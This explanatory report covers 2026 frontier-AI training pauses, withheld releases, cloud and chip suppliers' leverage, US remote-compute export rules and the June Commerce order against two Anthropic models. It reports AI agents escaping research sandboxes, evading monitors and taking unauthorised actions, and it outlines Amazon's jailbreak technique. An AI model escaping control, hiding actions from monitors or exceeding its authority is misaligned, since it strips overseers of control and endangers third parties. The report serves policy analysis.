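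OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services, and some of these weaknesses let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It also blocked internet access during frontier training.

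The exercise also benefited people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in a widely used data compression tool, and that corrected versions came out after OpenAI disclosed the problem. OpenAI said only that it had found no route from its own systems to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may exist.

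### Releases that OpenAI, Google and Meta held back

On 28 September, before training had resumed, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributed the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributed it to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer cancelling a planned release because of how the model behaved in tests. The summer pauses had mostly responded to harm outside the company or to a model's general level of skill. Even without a public release, however, such a model could still exceed its authority while working for OpenAI's own staff.

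Two days later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a restricted group and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A limited release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model while still letting some outsiders find its faults. It gives less protection against a model that acts on its own, because such a model may need only one user with enough tools.

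Meta's delay of Muse is the least documented of these stops. Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns. He also implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A Muse model had hacked another company during a misconfigured security test, an incident KTVU dates to 5 August, but it is unclear whether this caused the delay. Without knowing how long the delay would last or what would end it, outsiders cannot tell how much caution it involved.

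### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's longest known stop was its delay of Mythos, which Amodei says lasted four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He wrote on X that the delay lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay by a critic of Anthropic.

Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in late July triggered the summer pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan describes a pause of several weeks in the training of unreleased models. Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives a narrower account, in which the company paused RL environments it considered higher-risk and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

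The pause took staff away from commercial work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the long first stage of a training run, switched to safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This requirement gives managers a reason to finish the repairs, although Anthropic still decided when a team had met the criteria.

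#### The delay announced in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called the step proactive and denied that any security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

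Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and reviewed its training data. Smaller-scale research continued throughout the delay.

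Amodei argued that six weeks matters when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay. An index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forces some funds to buy it.

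News reports differ on which releases Anthropic has paused. Scripps News, carrying a CNN story, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today says the pause covers "some" frontier models and will last until Anthropic has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also refers to "some" launches. None of these reports names a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which supports the narrower account unless the pause began after that date. The best-supported conclusion is that Anthropic is holding back certain frontier models while it continues to sell and update others.

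#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also adopted what it calls an experimental rule for internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei presents the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

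The wait gives evaluators two weeks to find a problem before the model can influence its successors. Whether it slows anything depends on how Anthropic classifies its research, since a tool that helps researchers understand a model's mistakes might serve both safety and capability. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company is known to check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, so he evidently considers two weeks too short in the long run.

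### Who checked the stops

In every case, the company that imposed the halt also decided when it could end. Amodei said he could extend the November delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In September, OpenAI's test for ending its halt was its own confidence. A developer knows its systems best, so its judgement has some value, but it also loses money every day the halt continues.

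The companies' safety frameworks did little to bind them. PC Gamer reported that in February Anthropic dropped its framework's promise to stop training models that cross specific danger thresholds. The company now promises safeguards and published evaluations instead. OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to a threshold in its framework, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting that document at the time. Replacing an outdated framework may well make it stricter, but the developer can also use the rewrite to remove a threshold.

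In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes one broader promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would discover that he was wrong. Without an observable test, nobody else can tell whether the condition for stopping has been met.

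Two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and published their findings on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The findings came out three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, so the public could not use them to judge whether the restart was safe.

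METR also worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches. METR reported that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. These findings support Anthropic's reason for restricting the use of new models in research, but they don't show whether the summer pause worked. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

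Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz finds that neither has fully done so, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. No evaluator is known to have the right to stop a run or block a restart. Evaluators can warn the company and, where their agreements allow it, the public.

Anthropic's November delay is hard to verify because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches finds indirect support in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. A false statement there could expose the company to legal liability. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic moved something, but doubts how much outsiders can learn from dates the company chose.

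### What the stops achieved

The companies could point to specific repairs that came from the pauses. OpenAI found and fixed ways out of its research environments, and Anthropic moved many people into security. Both companies might have done some of this without pausing. A pause lets a company make repairs while the dangerous activity is stopped, and it frees experts who would otherwise be busy with the next model.

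It is harder to say how much safer the restarted work was. OpenAI resumed its largest RL run on 28 August and had another escape 23 days later, so the August repairs had left at least one important gap. The company contained the second escape and the model gained only limited access, so the improved monitoring may have helped. There is no comparable group of unpaused runs to test this against, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

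The stops show that a frontier developer can interrupt an expensive activity at short notice and survive commercially. They have not tested whether a developer would keep a halt in place for a year or give up a model permanently. Apart from the withheld releases, the longest stop with a known duration lasted weeks, and most stops left the developer with other models to sell.

A halt at one company also did not bind any other. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had argued against pausing alone because this would mainly change which laboratory led the field. OpenAI's September pause was too short to test that prediction, but competitors carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended.

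## Can a cloud provider or chip supplier stop a developer?

Most frontier developers depend on other companies for hardware. Many rent computers in a cloud provider's data centres for at least some of their work. Those that own their data centres still buy chips that another company designed or made. A cloud provider can shut down anything running on its machines without the customer's consent, but the developer may be able to continue on other machines.

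### Five ways to withhold compute

| Lever | What it stops | How fast | How the developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new capacity | The next training run, or growth in a service | Months, when the capacity would have come online | Rent elsewhere or build |
| Suspend an account | Training, internal use and services on that provider's machines | Minutes to hours | Use chips and copies of the weights held elsewhere |
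| Cut power or outside network | Power: everything at the site. Network: mainly services | Seconds | Move to another site, or install generators and a second connection |
| Remove a model from a cloud marketplace | One sales channel | Hours | Sell directly or through another marketplace |
| Refuse to sell or service chips | Expansion, and later training runs | Months to years | Rent chips, buy another make, or go through resellers |

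Refusing to sell a developer capacity is legally the easiest option, because the provider has not yet promised anything, but it does not affect a training run already under way.

Suspending an account is much faster. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, suspended the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence, little more than a day after warning it. Parler sued, but a judge declined to order AWS to restore service, and the site stayed offline for about five weeks until it found another host. A frontier developer would find it harder to switch providers, because a training run needs thousands of AI chips with very fast connections between them, while a website can run on ordinary servers.

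A suspended developer could also lose access to its weights if it kept the only copies in that account. Keeping a spare copy elsewhere is easy. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) is roughly 14 terabytes, including the extra values needed to resume training. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can move that in under 20 minutes. A developer with a spare copy would therefore mainly need to find other chips to resume.

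Cutting the power stops everything at a site, and the developer loses whatever the run had computed since its last checkpoint. Cutting only the outside network stops customers from using the service, but a training run can continue because its chips communicate over cables inside the building. The developer's staff might then be unable to monitor the run, which is bad if they suspect the model is misbehaving. An electricity company usually has a legal duty to serve its customers, and a developer with its own generators may not need the company's power. xAI, for example, has used gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis.

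Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock let customers use other developers' models through their existing cloud accounts. Since November 2025, Anthropic has sold Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, so no single cloud company can take the model off the market.

Chip suppliers would be the slowest to stop a developer, because chips keep working after the supplier stops cooperating. Withholding repairs would not halt a developer quickly either. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 2% of the cluster.

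### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using compute providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would secure the hardware, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers were doing and help enforce the rules. They could gather most of the information they need for this without reading a customer's data.

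A provider knows who pays, which chips they rent and for how long. It can also measure power use and network traffic. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas the load from a public service rises and falls with demand. The provider can estimate a run's size from a simple product:

*total operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds*

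Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure helps a regulator find the largest runs, but it doesn't show whether a model can hack a bank or whether it deceives its evaluators. A dangerous model can draw the same power as a harmless one of the same size. If a customer splits its work between two providers, each sees only part of the total, so somebody would have to combine their records to calculate it.

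A provider may learn about a problem from outsiders. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records rather than the customer's content, and in September it disabled some of the unit's services. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. A developer with similar warning could copy its model's weights elsewhere before the provider cut off access.

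### What the contract lets a provider do

The standard contracts of the three largest cloud providers give them wide powers to suspend customers. Under its customer agreement in 2024, AWS could suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to its services or to any third party. Google Cloud generally gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but could act at once to protect its infrastructure or comply with the law. Microsoft's online subscription agreement allowed it to suspend only the smallest necessary part of the service, and only while the cause lasted. AWS and Google could also end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

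A provider could plausibly use such clauses against agents that were attacking another company from the provider's machines, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It would be harder to use them against a training run that might produce a dangerous model, since the run may not have harmed anyone or broken any policy. Terminating the contract with thirty days' notice avoids a dispute over harm or policy violations, but gives the developer a month to move elsewhere.

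Frontier developers also negotiate their own contracts, which can replace the standard terms and are mostly confidential. The public therefore knows much less about what AWS may do to Anthropic than about what it may do to an ordinary customer. A developer that has committed billions of dollars to a provider is likely to ask for protection against sudden suspension.

### Renting from one cloud, from several, or owning the machines

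A developer that rents everything from one cloud gives that provider something close to a unilateral power to halt its work, at least until it finds other chips. OpenAI was once in roughly this position with Microsoft. By the end of 2025 the largest American developers had all moved away from it or had never been in it:

| Developer | Main sources of compute at the end of 2025 | Suppliers that had invested or agreed to | Suppliers with rival models |
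|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon | Microsoft, Nvidia | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, with a new contract for Microsoft's cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Google | Its own data centres, largely with chips of its own design | Mainly its own supplier | Mainly its own supplier |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, plus CoreWeave and Google | None known | Google |
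| xAI | Its own data centres around Memphis, with Nvidia chips | Nvidia | Nvidia, on a smaller scale |

If Amazon had suspended Anthropic's account then, it would have interrupted any run on Amazon's machines. Anthropic could have moved its most important work to Google's machines, but other work would have suffered. The move would have taken engineering effort because the two companies design different chips, though Anthropic already used both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft acting together could have stopped much more. Spreading work across several providers turns one provider's unilateral power to stop a developer into a power they hold jointly.

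Microsoft lost some of its leverage over OpenAI in the October 2025 reorganisation, when it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. Its stake in OpenAI still gives it a reason to keep the company running, and Amazon and Google have the same reason to keep Anthropic running. But all three also sell models that compete with their customers' models, so one of them could gain customers by cutting off a rival and calling it a safety measure. A supplier that cuts off a developer without an outside finding of danger should expect an antitrust complaint.

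A cloud provider cannot cut off a developer that owns its data centres. That developer still needs new chips, though, and there are fewer alternative suppliers of chips than of cloud computing. Nvidia dominates the market, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and most of their competitors. TSMC could therefore hold back nearly every developer's growth over a few years.

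### The US rule on overseas compute

A government can keep a developer from switching to another provider by requiring every provider to obtain a licence before serving certain customers. The United States had already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, and in November 2026 it tried using such a requirement to stop them from renting those chips abroad.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced the rule on 15 November and said it would close a way around existing limits on chip shipments. The department had long treated renting out computing capacity differently from exporting chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes earlier BIS guidance that a company that provides only computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside export controls.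 Data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere grew on that understanding.

An interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides compute above 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles.

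Exceeding the limit of 12 million TPP takes 758 H100 chips or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At 16 bits per value, the limit equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training run reaches 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, a run of that size would take about 386 days under the limit, or half that with 8-bit values. The limit leaves room for experiments and smaller models but makes a frontier run impractically slow.

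#### Who has to check the customers

BIS has no staff inside a Malaysian data centre, so it relies on the companies that sell the chips and those that hold them. A seller must obtain evidence of how a data centre screens its customers and their ultimate owners. If the data centre does not provide this, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

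An operator that starts providing compute above the limit to a covered company needs permission, even if the chips were already in place, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers access through an intermediary and access spread across linked data centres. Covering linked sites makes it hard to divide one large training run among several small ones, though unconnected sites below the limit could still do separate, smaller jobs.

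Earlier export policy had also addressed customer identification. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration ended. A rule published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026 made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient checking for unauthorised remote users. The November rule extends such checks to data centres worldwide. It requires providers to do some of the record-keeping and verification that Heim and colleagues envisaged, but it screens customers by nationality rather than by the danger of their models.

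#### What the rule does to existing services

Operators that already provided compute above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), BIS set the deadline at 17 February 2027 in guidance issued on 1 December, where it also promised to review requests case by case. Morrison Foerster reports that operators which continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

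The threat works on operators that want more American chips. An operator that already has all the chips it needs and few other ties to the United States could ignore the threat for some time. BIS can therefore halt a Chinese developer's work in a third country only if the local operator complies or the local government helps.

The rule's legal position is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that it does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the agency power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. An operator or chip maker could argue in court that BIS has claimed a power it had asked Congress to grant. BIS, however, maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it has told companies that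 broke this requirement to report themselves.

According to the National Law Review, the rule covers only foreign data centres, because chips installed in the United States have not left the country. The rule would therefore not prevent a Chinese developer from renting a large cluster in Virginia, though few American providers are likely to want that contract. The rule also exempts data centres that provide compute only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

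A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. If so, one supplier cut off new hardware within days, although the servers already there kept running.

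### Did the rule stop Z.ai or Moonshot?

Z.ai and Moonshot AI, two of China's leading developers, have both reportedly fallen behind schedule or expect to. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, and suggests more than one cause.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic had been blocking accounts that they suspected of this. The new rule can hardly explain the missed date, since it had been in force for only a week when the report appeared and existing services could continue until February. The source expected the rule to delay the release further, to the first quarter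 of 2027 or later. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations said the company expected that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute, and that capacity within China could not make up the shortfall. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. The longer interval is Moonshot's forecast for a complete cut-off, although some coverage has treated it as a delay that has already happened.

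The rule's most direct known effect is on a cluster that Moonshot had not yet begun to use. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that the company dropped a contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week BIS announced the rule. Moonshot declined to comment. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reported that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, compared with the usual 15% or so, and that the cluster was due to start work as early as 2027. A developer that accepts such terms has few good alternatives. No report links the rule to a training run being stopped midway.

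#### Ways round the rule

Two weeks before the rule, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot wanted capacity from European neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Moonshot mainly wanted to run existing models but had also asked about training clusters. Moonshot can no longer use Europe to get around the limit for large runs, because the limit applies in every foreign country. A European provider could still serve Moonshot below the limit or apply for a licence.

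Developers may also be able to rent banned chips inside China. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* cites a Bloomberg report on documents showing that Moonshot signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, at about four and a half times the American price. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) notes that Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, and each server held the usual eight chips, Moonshot obtained 256 chips. That is slightly more than the rule would allow at a foreign site without a licence, but far too few for a frontier training run. A determined buyer can evidently get some banned chips, though perhaps not enough for such a run.

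The larger unknown is how well Chinese chips can support training. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depended more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers did, while Z.ai and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. The Business Times reported that Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chip makers.

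Developers can also replace suppliers of training data. As answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to collect, Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's models, which were still accessible.

These measures largely cannot stop the use of models whose weights are already public. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published the weights of several models, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how outside companies can host them when the developer lacks the chips to serve customers. A compute shortage may slow Moonshot's own service without removing access to its models.

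By early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have abandoned a training run because of the rule. A delay of several months would still be valuable if somebody used it to make the next model safer, but the rule does not require this. The effect may also fade. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, while a move to domestic chips could leave Chinese developers less vulnerable to the next restriction.

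## What happened when the US government stopped a model in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export law to two finished AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide within five hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

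### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that passed risky requests, such as those about hacking, to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

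Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The Financial Times, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, instead dated the conversation with Bessent to 12 June and said Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials.

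Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take them down, citing a national security threat without giving details. In the government's version, which Digital Today relayed from Politico, officials had asked for a voluntary takedown within 24 hours and Anthropic had rebuffed them. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

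A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to give any "foreign person" access to it anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

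### What Amazon's researchers had found

The best outside description of the jailbreak, quoted by Mowshowitz, comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could in theory compare the repaired code with the original to find the vulnerability and build an attack on it.

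Anthropic gives a similar account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) but adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including its Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

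If those results are right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But the results rest on Anthropic's account alone, and the company had a strong interest in getting its product back. Moussouris supports part of that account. She says the researchers put the same requests to Opus, and she considers the work routine for people who defend software. But she was assessing a report, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi comes from Anthropic. That comparison also covers only the tasks in the report, so it doesn't rule out that the same technique could get more dangerous results from Fable 5 on harder code.

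### How the models came back

Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did say that about the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the department's order.

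The first approval came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. His letter lifted the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. It left the controls on Fable 5 in place, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because it had a short list of known users while Fable 5 was open to anyone. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

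Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign staff and computing power to help test them. It is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure.

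Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. The Commerce Department decided when Anthropic could resume, whereas developers that paused their own work in 2026 made that decision themselves. The department could bargain over future models while the current ones earned nothing.

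### The government's order and Anthropic's hand on the switch

The government didn't need Anthropic's consent, because export rules let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by informing it. The requirement took effect at once. But Anthropic's staff, not government officials, turned off the servers. If they had refused, the government would have needed prosecutors, a court or the cloud providers to get the same result, and none of them would necessarily have managed it by 10 p.m.

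The government had formal authority backed by penalties, but it could halt the models that evening only if the company complied. Compliance was easy to get because Anthropic's leaders and much of its business were in the United States, and it had filed confidentially for a stock listing a few weeks earlier. A developer abroad, or one with less to lose, might have resisted the order.

The order also did not require a worldwide shutdown. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition of a foreign person excludes American citizens and lawful residents. Anthropic could therefore have kept serving them within the United States if it had known who they were. Anthropic said it could not sort its users, and others found that claim believable. The head of a company that builds AI agents for national security work called the rule "the most impossible thing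 to enforce". A developer that checked identity documents when customers signed up could have complied and kept much of its American business.

Lutnick may have been counting on the missing checks. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei told Lutnick on the phone, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If so, the government got a broader halt than it had put in writing, but only because Anthropic lacked a particular technical system.

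The order restricted who could receive two models but did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the weights stayed where they were. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. Sixteen days after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with it, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

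#### Legal grounds that no court tested

Lutnick's legal grounds were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation aimed at military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter covered people of every foreign nationality. Mayer Brown concludes that the model's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

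It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, and the November rule on rented chips is open to much the same doubt. Harvard Law Review points out that someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a model's answers make distillation possible, but export rules do not treat technology as released merely because someone could extract it.

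Lawyers disagreed about the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after the controls were lifted, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

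Anthropic itself did not sue. Mowshowitz guessed that it would probably have won if a judge had reached the merits, but that suing would mostly have ended the chance of a settlement. A company in that position has good reason to obey an order it believes is unlawful. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same choice, with no court ruling to rely on.

### Executive Order 14,409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a different approach. He had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, and the June version was scaled back, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR.

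The order requires the government to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and cybersecurity agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer would choose those partners together.

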